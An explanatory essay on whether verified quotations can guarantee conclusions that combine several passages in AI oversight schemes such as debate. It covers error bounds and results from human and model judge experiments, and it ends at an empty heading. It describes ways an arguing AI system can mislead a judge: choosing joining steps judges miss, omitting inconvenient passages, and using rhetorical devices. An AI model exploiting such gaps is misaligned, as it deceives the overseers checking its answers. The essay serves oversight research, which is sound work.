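# Whether verified quotations are enough when a conclusion combines several passages

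## What checking a quotation establishes and what it leaves open

Quotation checking is a way of supervising an AI system when the supervisor cannot read the system's sources. The system supports its answer with passages copied word for word from documents, and a short program checks that the passages occur there. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, then decides whether to accept the answer, usually seeing only the answer, the quotations and the results of the check. The method is part of research on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that know more than they do or that work through more text than anyone has time to read.

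Many conclusions need more than one passage. An answer about a company's founder may take her name from one document and her birthplace from another. The judge then relies on both the quotations and the reasoning that combines them, but the program has checked only the quotations. Whether such a scheme can still guarantee a correct conclusion depends first on what the program establishes.

### How a program checks a quotation

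GopherCite, which DeepMind built in 2022 on a language model with 280 billion parameters, was designed so that it could not misquote a source. As Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) explain in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, the system sent the user's question to Google Search, gave the resulting pages to the model, and had it write a claim, a document's title and a quotation from that document in a fixed format. Once the model began a quotation, the software let it produce only text that appeared word for word on the page. Without that restriction, and after brief fine-tuning, the model quoted perfectly only about 75% of the time.

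The software guaranteed the quotation's wording. Human raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. If a rater needed any further information, the answer counted as unsupported.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran the check after the model had written its text. They studied debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The debaters could read a science-fiction story of roughly 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The judge could not. Each quotation went through the following steps:

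1. The debater puts the quotation between tags.
2. The program normalises the quotation and the story, turning both into lower case and stripping the punctuation.
3. The program searches the normalised story for the normalised quotation as one unbroken string.
4. If the search succeeds, the program marks the quotation as verified, and otherwise as unverified.

The judge was told to trust only verified quotations. Khan and colleagues' results favoured debate over the alternatives they tried, but they limit these results to settings with a verification tool of this kind. Without one, a debater on the wrong side could make up a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out. Even with the tool, model judges sometimes gave weight to quotations marked as unverified.

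A program that requires identical characters will reject an accurate quotation over a line break or a curly apostrophe. Normalising the text first avoids this, but a program that strips too much will accept altered quotations. If it deletes all punctuation, for example, "1.5 million" in the source becomes "15 million", and the program accepts a quotation with the wrong figure.

Legal quotations are hard to check because lawyers routinely quote selectively. *GRACE* (2026), a project on Canadian law, found that its model often joined the opening words of a provision to the one subparagraph that applied and left out the text between them. A plain string search would classify such a quotation as a fabrication. GRACE therefore sorts quotations into six tiers: exact; normalised; cleaned of things like section notes; assembled from fragments that each occur in the act; partial, where the program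 finds at least half of the fragments; and unsupported. It discards questions whose citations fall into the last two tiers. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for detecting invented legal citations, also has rules for checking selective quotations. An ellipsis may stand only for omitted text, and the checker leaves words with a bracketed letter, such as "[W]here", out of the search.

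The tier for assembled quotations deserves some suspicion because its definition requires only that each fragment occur somewhere in the act. A quotation could join the opening of one section to a subparagraph of another and still qualify, though the result might state a rule that the act does not contain. The problem of combining passages can therefore arise within a single quotation.

### Four questions about a quoted argument

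At the bottom of any argument from documents stand statements that someone checks directly against a source instead of deriving them from other statements. Call such a statement a leaf. Four separate questions decide whether a conclusion built on leaves deserves acceptance:

1. Is the quotation in the source?
2. Does the passage say what the leaf says?
3. Is the source right?
4. Does the conclusion follow from the leaves together?

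A string match answers whether the quotation is in the source, and nothing else on the list.

Checking whether a passage says what the leaf says requires reading it. The words "Mira founded Acme" occur in the sentence "Nobody now believes that Mira founded Acme", and a program that searches for the shorter string will find it. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) report a real case in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*. In their system, two models propose quotations for or against a claim, code checks each quotation against the text (a check they trace back to Khan and colleagues), and another model, the auditor, judges what the quotation establishes. In one test, they gave the system only passages written for other claims. The claim under review was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. One passage, about an unrelated news story, named "a prank website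 called React 365" as the place where a statement had appeared. Both proposing models quoted it against the vegan claim, the auditor agreed, and the system judged the claim refuted. The quotation was genuine, but its only connection to the claim was the number 365.

More recent checkers generally separate whether a quotation is accurate from whether it supports the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), on clinical answers, tests for a verbatim match first and only then judges support. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tells its legal checker that a page on the right topic may still fail to support the specific proposition. A leaf is verified if it passes both tests, meaning that the program has found its quotation in the cited source and the passage states the leaf's claim.

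A claim backed by a verified quotation can still be false, because the source may be wrong or not meant literally. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them, citing a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as supported. Across the full set of trick questions that included these two, Menick and colleagues report that 59% of the answers were plausible and supported, but only 22% were truthful and informative.

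The last question, whether the conclusion follows, hardly arose for GopherCite because each answer rested on a single quotation. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues described this as a limitation in *GopherCite* (2022), DeepMind's announcement of the system, noting that some claims need several pieces of evidence and an argument for why the claim follows from them.

From here on, we assume favourable answers to the other three questions: every quotation is genuine, every passage says what its leaf says, and every source is right. Each assumption sometimes fails in practice, but together they let us examine the step from the leaves to the conclusion on its own.

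### The founder of Acme

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, constructed a small example to explain how a fact-checker searches for evidence. It serves just as well to show how evidence combines. There are three leaves:

- Mira founded Acme.
- Mira was born in Alder.
- Alder is a city in France.

The conclusion is "The founder of Acme was born in France". The argument has two joining steps, which are inferences that combine two or more statements to reach a further one. The first combines the leaves about Mira to get "The founder of Acme was born in Alder". The second combines that statement with the leaf about Alder to get the conclusion.

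No single leaf is enough. The sentence about Acme mentions no birthplace, the sentence about Mira's birth mentions neither Acme nor France, and the sentence about Alder mentions no person. This is joint support, in which several passages together support a claim that none of them supports alone. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, apply the same idea to the notes that AI agents store about past conversations, where a valid note may draw on remarks made weeks apart. *Time and Space* (2026), on personal assistants, gives the example of a family relationship that a registration slip, a bank transfer and a chat message establish together. It requires that the cited passages jointly entail the claim and that the answer list all of them.

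The conclusion can be false even when all three sentences are true. This happens if Mira was born in a Scottish village called Alder and an accurate gazetteer describes a French city of the same name. Every quotation still passes the string match, every passage supports its leaf, and every source is right, but the founder of Acme was not born in France. The first joining step still holds, but the second fails because it treats the two places as one.

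In one of the search procedures that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, the system answers a question, has a program check the supporting quotation, and inserts the accepted answer into the next query. For example, it must answer "Who founded Acme?" with "Mira" before it can search for her birthplace. Because the system carries a name from one query to the next, a search for "Alder" may well return the French city, which is likely to have more written about it than a Scottish village.

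Shared names cause the same problem outside constructed examples. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) uses 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, each shared by an average of 4.6 entries, and shows how to prompt language models to write biographies under them. Each statement in a biography could be true of someone with that name, even though the biography as a whole described no real person.

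### Two ways for a check to fail

A checking procedure should be sound, meaning that it does not accept false or unsupported conclusions, and complete, meaning that it accepts conclusions that are true and supported. In the Acme example, accepting the argument about the Scottish Mira violates soundness, and rejecting the argument about the French Mira violates completeness. It is easy to achieve only one of these properties, since a judge who rejects every argument is sound and a judge who accepts every argument is complete.

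*Actions with Receipts* (2026) describes an automatic test for whether a passage supports a claim. After confirming the quotation, the program accepts the claim if it appears verbatim in the passage, or if at least half of its distinct words do, ignoring one-letter words. If a claim cites several passages, only one has to meet this test. The rule is deliberately crude, which makes its results easy to reproduce.

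In the original example, with Alder in France, the rule rejects a conclusion that the three passages together establish. "The founder of Acme was born in France" has eight distinct words. "Mira was born in Alder" contains three of them, "Alder is a city in France" two, and "Mira founded Acme" one, so no passage reaches half. The rule accepts the false claim "Mira was born in Scotland" because "Mira was born in Alder" contains four of its five words.

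If a careful reader replaced the word count, they would catch the claim about Scotland. But if they judged one passage at a time, they would still reject the true conclusion about France, because no single passage supports it.

### Common kinds of joining step

A joining step can depend on assumptions other than identity. The examples below show the most common kinds in arguments from documents. In each row, the conclusion may be false even if the leaves are all true.

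| Kind of step | Leaves | Conclusion | What no leaf states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared identity | Mira was born in Alder. Alder is a city in France. | Mira was born in France. | Both sentences concern the same Alder. |
| Shared date | Mira ran Acme in 2019. Acme moved to Lyon in 2019. | Acme moved to Lyon under Mira. | She was in charge in the month of the move. |
| Arithmetic | Acme employs 40 engineers. Acme employs 25 managers. | Acme employs 65 engineers and managers. | Nobody is both. |
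| Comparison | Acme earned 12 million. Its rival earned 10 million. | Acme earned more. | The figures share a currency and a period. |
| Cause | Acme raised its prices in March. Its sales fell in April. | The price rise reduced sales. | Sales would have held up otherwise. |
| Generalisation | The Lyon plant passed inspection. The Paris plant passed inspection. | All of Acme's plants passed. | There is no third plant. |

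An added causal claim is easy to overlook because it can be a single word. Liu and Zhao give the note "The user moved to Boston because of the new job". Evidence that the user moved and evidence that the user had a new job do not show that the job caused the move. They also describe a note from a public dataset. In the conversations, a woman hoped to set up a sports academy and, separately, had a supportive circle of friends and contacts. The note described her as actively building the academy with that circle's support. It presented a plan as an activity and connected the support to the academy, although the conversations never linked the two.

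A generalisation can need more supporting passages than it is practical to quote. Menick and colleagues mention the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Supporting it naively would mean listing the occupations of every president, and the list would also have to be complete.

A rule that guards against faulty comparisons can also block correct ones. One claim that Pavlíček and colleagues gave their quotation-checking system was that tourism forms 24% of Kenya's GDP. The evidence contained three figures, 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%, and in one run the auditor accepted them as a refutation. But a rule in the code required the claim to state the period for any numerical comparison, and this claim stated none. The system declined to decide under all six assignments of models they tried. The rule protects against the real mistake of comparing figures from different years, but here it blocked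 a correct refutation that three models, each judging alone, had reached from the same evidence.

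## Why true passages do not settle a conclusion drawn from them

The founder of Acme was born in France if Alder is the French city, but not if it is the Scottish village. The three passages are true in either case, so checking them alone cannot establish whether she was born in France.

### Two cases with the same verdicts

Suppose a procedure checks each leaf, records a yes or a no, and uses only these records to decide whether to accept the conclusion. It records three yeses for both the French Mira and the Scottish Mira, so it must give the same answer in both cases. If it accepts, the Scottish case makes it unsound, and if it rejects, the French case makes it incomplete.

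Deciding at random does not help. A procedure that accepts three yeses with probability p is wrong with probability p in the Scottish case and 1 − p in the French case, so the two error rates always add up to one. Checking the leaves more carefully does not help either, since they are already true, and their text cannot distinguish the cases because it is identical in both. The cases differ in which Alder each source refers to, and a reader can learn that only from the text around the quotations or from other documents.

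Liu and Zhao prove a general version of this argument for stored notes. Two notes can mention the same things and come with the same evidence, but differ in a relation that the evidence supports in only one of them. A checker that receives only a list of the things mentioned gets identical input for both notes, so it must give them the same score. The result does not cover a checker that still has access to the relation or the original note.

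FActScore, a widely used measure of factual accuracy, can give a perfect score to a biography that mixes up different people. It splits a text into short statements, checks each against a source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that pass. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* describes a biography of "Dick Hanley", written by a language model, that scored 100%. It gave his year of birth as 1936, which is right for a swimmer of that name, and his year of death as 1970, which is right for an American football figure. The paper's proposed fix, D-FActScore, first groups the statements that a reader would take to be about one person, then checks the whole group against one person's Wikipedia page. A biography that merged three men called John Hemming scored 100% on FActScore but 71% on D-FActScore. The fix works because it also checks that the statements are about the same person, which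 checking each statement separately does not do.

*Atomic-SNLI* (2026) splits a sentence into minimal facts and counts the sentence as supported exactly when a given text supports all of them. Combining separate verdicts this way is correct as long as the facts together preserve the sentence's full meaning. If a program splits "Acme's sales fell because it raised its prices" into "Acme's sales fell" and "Acme raised its prices", it drops the causal claim before the checking begins, and the sentence can pass without any evidence that the price increase caused the fall in sales.

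### Checkers that score one passage at a time

Some checkers compare the conclusion itself with the passages, but with only one passage at a time. They give each passage a score for how well it supports the claim and accept the claim if the best score is high enough. Liu and Zhao prove a "single-span evidence boundary" for such checkers, a span being a single piece of evidence:

- **Assumptions.** Two passages together support a claim, and neither supports it alone. The checker accepts the claim only if the best single-passage score exceeds a threshold. Every single-passage score lies below that threshold.
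- **Result.** The checker rejects the claim, although the two passages support it.
- **Proof.** The best score is one of the single-passage scores. Since all of these lie below the threshold, so does the best one.

The same proof works for three passages or thirty. The word-count rule from the previous section is a checker of this kind. Its best score for the true conclusion about the French Mira was three words out of eight, below its threshold of one half.

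A checker can avoid the result by giving a high score to a passage that does not support the claim by itself. Suppose it scores "Mira was born in Alder" highly enough to accept "The founder of Acme was born in France". It would then accept the same claim from the same passage even if someone else, born in Norway, had founded Acme. In general, if a passage does not support a claim, the passage can be true while the claim is false, and a checker that scores the passage highly would accept the claim in that case too. So a checker that relies on the best single passage cannot be both sound and complete for claims that need joint support.

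Comparing a summary with its source sentence by sentence can catch errors that comparing them whole misses. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) looked for summaries that departed from their source documents, using a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. When the model was given a whole document and a summary with an unsupported last sentence, its estimated probability of entailment was 0.91. *SummaC* then compared every document sentence with every summary sentence and kept the best score for each summary sentence. These scores were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and the low score identified the unsupported sentence. However, with this method, a summary sentence that draws on two document sentences at once may look unsupported.

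Liu and Zhao say they make no claim about checkers that score several passages together, and such checkers are common. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) joins all the passages cited for a statement and tests whether the combined text entails it. It checks passages individually only to find irrelevant citations. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) likewise judges combined sources to see whether they fully support a claim, and individual sources to see whether each citation contributes.

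A joint checker still needs to be given the right passages. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) gives an example whose conclusion is that some German politician sat in both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. One premise is that Heinrich Schmidt was a German politician, and another is that he belonged to both bodies. The person who wrote the reasoning cited only the second, so the check failed even though the conclusion followed from the two premises together.

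Finding the missing passages can take a lot of work. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) points out that choosing citations means searching for a set of sources that together entail a text, rather than scoring each source separately. Twenty candidate passages can form 190 pairs, and more than a million sets in total.

Reading the passages together does not distinguish the two Miras either. "Mira was born in Alder" and "Alder is a city in France" look equally convincing in both cases. Liu and Zhao found in their experiments that models often accept unsupported combinations of plausible facts.

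### When true leaves are enough

An argument is deductively valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. If every joining step is valid and every leaf is true, the conclusion is true, and the judge needs no further evidence. In an argument built from quotations, the steps are valid only if names, dates and terms keep the same meaning from one passage to the next. A step in which a word changes its meaning is invalid, but it looks valid because the sentences share the word.

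Writing out the step from Mira's birthplace to her country of birth shows what it needs:

- Mira was born in the place that her birth record calls Alder.
- The place that the gazetteer calls Alder is a city in France.
- The birth record and the gazetteer mean the same place.
- That place was already in France when Mira was born.

These four statements together imply that Mira was born in France, but the quotations supply only the first two. The statement that both documents mean the same place is false for the Scottish Mira. The statement about dates can also be false, even when both documents mean the same place. Strasbourg is now in France, but someone born there in 1900 was born in Germany.

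Technical terms can shift in meaning in the same way. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. One possible fault on its checklist is using "uplift", the help an AI system gives an attacker, in a stricter sense near the top of an argument than in the claims underneath. Each claim can be true in its own sense of the word even though the lower claims do not establish the higher one.

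Many useful inferences are not deductive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the standard example of someone who has seen a thousand white swans and concludes that all swans are white. The observations may make the conclusion likely, but they do not guarantee it.

If a deductive step is valid, adding another true premise can never make its conclusion false. But further evidence can overturn the conclusion of a non-deductive step even when all its premises are true. One black swan refutes the conclusion that all swans are white, although the thousand observations of white swans remain true. Reports that Acme's plants in Lyon and Paris passed inspection may suggest that all its plants passed, until another report shows that the Nantes plant failed. A fall in Acme's sales after a price rise may suggest that the rise caused it, but that explanation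 becomes weaker if a trade journal reports that every company in the industry lost sales that month.

When a step is not deductive, the quoted passages that support it must be complete enough as well as true. A string match cannot show that they are complete enough, because it checks only the passages that were quoted. The system arguing for the conclusion usually chooses the quotations, so it may also leave out a passage deliberately. A judge who has not read the sources sees the reports from Lyon and Paris but cannot tell that there is also one from Nantes.

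An author can sometimes make such a step deductive by adding a premise about completeness, such as "Acme's only plants are in Lyon and Paris". This helps because the judge can then ask for evidence of the premise, perhaps from a company register. But that evidence must show that nothing is missing, which a single quotation often cannot do. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for building safety cases, requires every reasoning step to be deductive but still requires a thorough search for defeaters, considerations that would undermine the argument.

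### Why the joining step cannot become just another premise

It may seem that an author could remove the problem by writing down every joining step and having someone check it like a leaf. Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 why this cannot be the whole solution. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue in the philosophy journal *Mind*, the Tortoise considers an argument from Euclid:

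- (A) If two things each equal a third, they equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle each equal a third thing.
- (Z) Those two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to use logic to force it to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C and still does not accept Z. Achilles therefore needs D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then E. When the narrator returns some months later, the notebook holds about a thousand steps and the Tortoise expects several million more.

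However many premises we add stating that the conclusion follows, somebody still has to draw it. In their introduction to Carroll's dialogue, Abeles and Moktefi (2017) note that it received no reply in his lifetime and that philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic. The usual lesson is that an argument needs rules of inference as well as premises, and that using a rule is different from adding another premise.

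Writing the steps down is still useful. In the Acme argument, "Both documents mean the same Alder" is a claim about the world that could be false. A judge can look for evidence about it, and stating it exposes the gap in the Scottish case. By contrast, "If all four of these statements are true, Mira was born in France" adds nothing for a judge who already understands the four statements. Carroll's regress concerns premises of this second kind. An author should therefore write down the factual assumptions and stop when only the inference remains.

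Checking must end at a step that the judge can see is right without further argument. In formal logic, a proof-checking program can replace the judge by applying a fixed rule, and it needs no extra premise saying that the rule may be used. When an argument is in ordinary language, the judge has to recognise that the conclusion follows, and will sometimes be mistaken.

### How the errors add up

We assume each leaf has some chance of being false despite the checks. We define a joining step's error as the chance that all its inputs are true and its output is false. This counts only mistakes the step itself introduces, so a false leaf isn't counted again at every step above it.

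If the conclusion is false, either the step that produced it made an error on true inputs or at least one of its inputs is false. A false input is either a leaf or the output of an earlier step, and in the second case the same reasoning applies to that earlier step. Because the argument has finitely many steps, tracing the false inputs back must end at a false leaf or at a joining step that turned true inputs into a false output.

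A false conclusion therefore requires at least one such error somewhere. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, which gives the bound:

**chance that the conclusion is false ≤ sum of the leaf errors + sum of the joining-step errors**

The philosopher Ernest Adams developed this idea for deductive arguments, where error can come only from the premises, not from the joining steps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Patrick Suppes first proved the inequality for that case in 1966.

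If an argument starts from 20 statements and each step combines two statements into one, reaching a single conclusion takes 19 steps. If each starting statement is 99% likely to be true and each step has a 2% chance of error, the starting statements contribute 20 × 1% = 20% and the steps contribute 19 × 2% = 38%. The chance of a false conclusion is therefore at most 58%, so the conclusion is at least 42% likely to be true. Counting only the starting statements would put that minimum at 80%.

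The table keeps the 20 leaves at 99% and varies the joining steps. The last column gives the chance that the argument contains no errors, assuming that leaf errors are independent and that each step has the stated reliability when everything before it is correct.

| Reliability of each joining step | Worst-case guarantee | Chance of no error, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 82% |
| 99% | 61% | 68% |
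| 98% | 42% | 56% |
| 97% | 23% | 46% |
| 95% | none | 31% |

Checking only the quotations gives no error rate for the steps that join them. If nothing is known about even one of those steps, its error rate could be as high as 100%, and the bound guarantees nothing, however reliable the quotations are. An average error rate from ordinary arguments may also mislead, because a system that wants to persuade the judge can choose the kinds of step that judges tend to get wrong, including steps whose errors nobody can locate.

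Long arguments need very reliable parts. To guarantee 95% reliability in the example above, each of the 39 leaves and steps would have to be about 99.87% reliable. Barrett and colleagues did a similar calculation for a seven-component fragment of a safety case. The fragment argued that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Each component needed about 99.3% confidence to give 95% overall, and they doubted that anyone could justify that much confidence in claims about the future.

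### When the worst case applies

The bound is exact when no two errors occur together and each one makes the conclusion false. Suppose there are 100 equally likely situations, and each of the 20 leaves is false in one of them and each of the 19 steps fails in two. If no two errors share a situation, 58 of the 100 contain an error and the argument is free of error in the other 42. Independent errors sometimes coincide, and the sum then counts the same situation more than once, so Barrett and colleagues are mistaken when they write that the sum is exact for independent errors.

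Such a worst case occurs in a lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. The statement that a given ticket will lose is 99.9% certain, but the 1,000 such statements together entail that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. Adams and Levine use this paradox to introduce their analysis in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, and show that the worst case is always logically possible when a deductive conclusion depends on every premise.

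Most arguments do better than the guaranteed minimum. If all 20 leaves came from one register and were wrong in the same 1% of situations, together they would add 1% to the possible error instead of 20%, and the guarantee in the main example would rise from 42% to 61%. A conclusion may also be true by luck, for example if Mira was born in Lyon but the record named another French city.

Bloomfield and Rushby had proposed the sum for safety cases, but in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) they no longer recommend it for general use. They object that it gives very low figures and takes little account of how the argument works. Barrett and colleagues add that a more thorough argument tends to score worse because it contains more claims. That criticism is fair if the error per step stays the same, but the bound improves if an author replaces one step that has a 2% error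 with two simpler steps at 0.5% each.

A conclusion can also be worded so that it does not depend on every premise being true. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say that they are Democrats. Each report is probably right, but it would be rash to conclude that exactly 629 of them are Democrats. "At least 600" is much safer, because it is false only if at least 30 of the 629 reports are wrong. Suppose that each report has a 1% chance of being wrong. The expected number of wrong reports is then 6.29, and the chance of 30 or more is at most 6.29 ÷ 30, or about 21%. "At least 600" is therefore at least 79% likely to be true, whether or not the errors are independent. For "exactly 629", the uncertainties of the reports add up to 6.29, which is far above one, so the sum guarantees no minimum probability.

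Separate lines of evidence for the same conclusion can help even more. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence in the claim, and a separate analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, both fail only 5% × 10% = 0.5% of the time, which leaves 99.5% confidence. We can multiply the doubts here because either method would be enough if it worked. Doing the same with the leaves about Mira and Alder would be a mistake, because the argument needs all of them.

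For three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%, Bloomfield and Rushby's formulas give 55% confidence in the conclusion if it needs all three claims and the worst case applies, and 99.7% if the claims are independent lines of support. The judge therefore can't interpret the percentages without knowing how the claims bear on the conclusion.

In the Acme case, a second argument might start from a school record and never mention Alder. If each argument had a guarantee of 42% and their errors were independent, both would fail at most 58% × 58% of the time, or about 34%, and the combined guarantee would rise to 66%. But independence needs separate evidence. If the school copied Mira's country of birth from the same mistaken biography that supplied the first argument, the second argument adds no support, and checking that both quotations are genuine would not show that the two documents share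 a source.

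## The view that a judge who sees the quotations can supply the missing step

On one view of quotation checking, the step that joins the passages needs no protection beyond a judge who reads the quotations. Judges are at a disadvantage because they have not read the sources, and the program makes up for this by confirming the wording of every passage they see. The joining step is written in ordinary language, so the judge can examine it directly, which a string match cannot do. Anyone who can follow "Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is in France" can also ask whether both mentions of Alder refer to the same place.

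A judge can ask which Alder is meant but can't tell from the three quotations, which would look the same whichever Alder it was. The view is therefore most plausible for debate, where a second AI system has the sources and a reason to attack the argument.

### How an opponent can expose the wrong Alder

Suppose Mira was born in the Scottish village. One system argues that the founder of Acme was born in France and quotes the three passages. The opposing system, which has the same documents, replies that the birth record refers to a different Alder and quotes the record's next line: "Her father kept the only inn in this part of Scotland." The program finds the line, and the judge can see that the step from Alder to France fails.

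The opponent has to quote a passage that connects Mira's own Alder to Scotland, as the line about the inn does. A gazetteer entry for a Scottish Alder would show only that two places share the name, and the opponent could quote it even if Mira were French. If she had been born in France, no accurate record would contain the line about the inn, and the program would mark an invented version as unverified.

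The opponent thus gives the judge information that checking the original three leaves could not, since anyone can add a genuine passage placing Mira's birth in Scotland only in the Scottish case. If a capable opponent has searched the documents and quotes no such passage, that is some evidence for France.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) give a real example in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. In the story being debated, an alien ship carries off a group of humans. The question was whether the ship's main concern was to deliver them unharmed to its masters or to bounty hunters who were hunting them. The writer defending the bounty hunter answer quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The quotation was genuine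 but did not support that conclusion. A second writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted the ship's explanation that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you".

A program can confirm that explanation, but no quotation can show that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The judge can still test that claim by asking the other side to quote a passage that mentions them.

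The writers also had a financial reason to find such replies. For each judge who chose the answer they had defended, they earned $0.20 if it was correct and $0.75 if it was incorrect, because incorrect answers are harder to defend.

### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

The first experiments found no benefit from adding arguments to quotations. They used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, had 14 writers argue for right and wrong answers, supporting each argument with one to three passages from the story. They gave 194 judges 90 seconds with the story and varied what else the judges saw. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer was one that had misled hurried readers and that careful readers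 had found the most tempting. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the selected passages added, and 71.7% with both the passages and the arguments.

Judges in this experiment also tended to prefer answers backed by more passages. When they saw arguments as well, each extra passage made them 4.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer. An argument may therefore seem more credible because of how many genuine quotations it contains, before anyone considers how they fit together.

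The two-turn experiment added a written reply to each argument and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each verdict. When the payments only mildly encouraged abstaining, judges with the story and passages were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also saw the arguments were right 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% of the time after reading the replies. The differences were not statistically significant.

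In both experiments the judges could search the story themselves, but only briefly. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judges entirely. Debaters could quote up to 250 characters in a 750-character turn, and the software highlighted the verbatim text. To avoid questions that one quotation would settle, the researchers used only questions that earlier readers had marked as needing more than one or two sentences of context. Most of the 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team.

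Each debater's score was log₂ *p*, where *p* is the final probability the judge assigned to that debater's answer. A debater who moved the judge from 10% to 90% raised this score from −3.3 to −0.15, so debaters had a strong incentive to expose bad arguments.

For comparison, judges also questioned a single adviser, who defended the right answer half of the time and the wrong one otherwise. Khan and colleagues used the same comparison for language models, with three rounds of debate and at most 900 words in all. They also measured how often judges chose correctly with no adviser. Guessing between two answers would be correct about 50% of the time.

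| Experiment | Debaters or adviser | Judge | No adviser | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human advisers who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. The GPT-4 debaters made no measurable difference, perhaps because they were poor at finding evidence. In their debates, 35% of the quoted text repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in the human debates.

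*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested model judges on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three of the tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, and a program checked their quotations. On these tasks, judges gave more accurate verdicts with debate than with one adviser or none, except for the weakest judge, which did no better with debate than alone. Every judge did best when it read the article.

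These comparisons make the single adviser look worse than it might be in practice, because the experimenters made it defend the wrong answer half of the time. Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser argue for the answer it would have chosen, which was right for 88% of the questions with hidden articles. Judges were more accurate overall with this adviser than with a debate in which one side defended its own choice. But when that choice was wrong, judges were much better at rejecting it after a debate. In the terms used earlier, adding an opponent improved soundness but somewhat reduced completeness.

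### Human and model judges in 2026

More recent debaters are far more capable, but most of the new experiments do not use checked quotations. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, with no hidden text to quote from. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reported a similar advantage for debate a year earlier.

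That experiment, published in 2025, used claims about COVID-19. Its human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% of the time after hearing one adviser.

Model judges gained less consistently from debate. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

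*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) studies a dispute that is closer to one about joining steps. Two models argued over who was guilty in a detective story that the human judge had not read. They were allowed to interpret the facts but not to invent any, so they differed mainly over what the facts showed together. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, an early anchor for the judge's opinion, or fallacious reasoning. The fallacies included generalising from too few cases and treating what happened first as the cause of what happened next.

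Across 369 judges, the devices moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points. The estimate for fallacies alone was 7.1 points and was not statistically significant. Ordinary debates might show a smaller effect, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one model judge. Speaking order had a larger effect than the devices. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second.

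*Beyond Risk Cues* (2026) describes ScamCourt, a system for detecting scam videos. A prosecution and a defence argue over each video, and a program confirms that every quoted text is an unbroken excerpt from the source it names. The designers separately require that the sources justify the conclusion, and they leave that check to the judge, who also sees the original video evidence. ScamCourt therefore avoids the problem of a judge who knows only the passages that the two sides chose.

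### Correct answers and unnoticed errors

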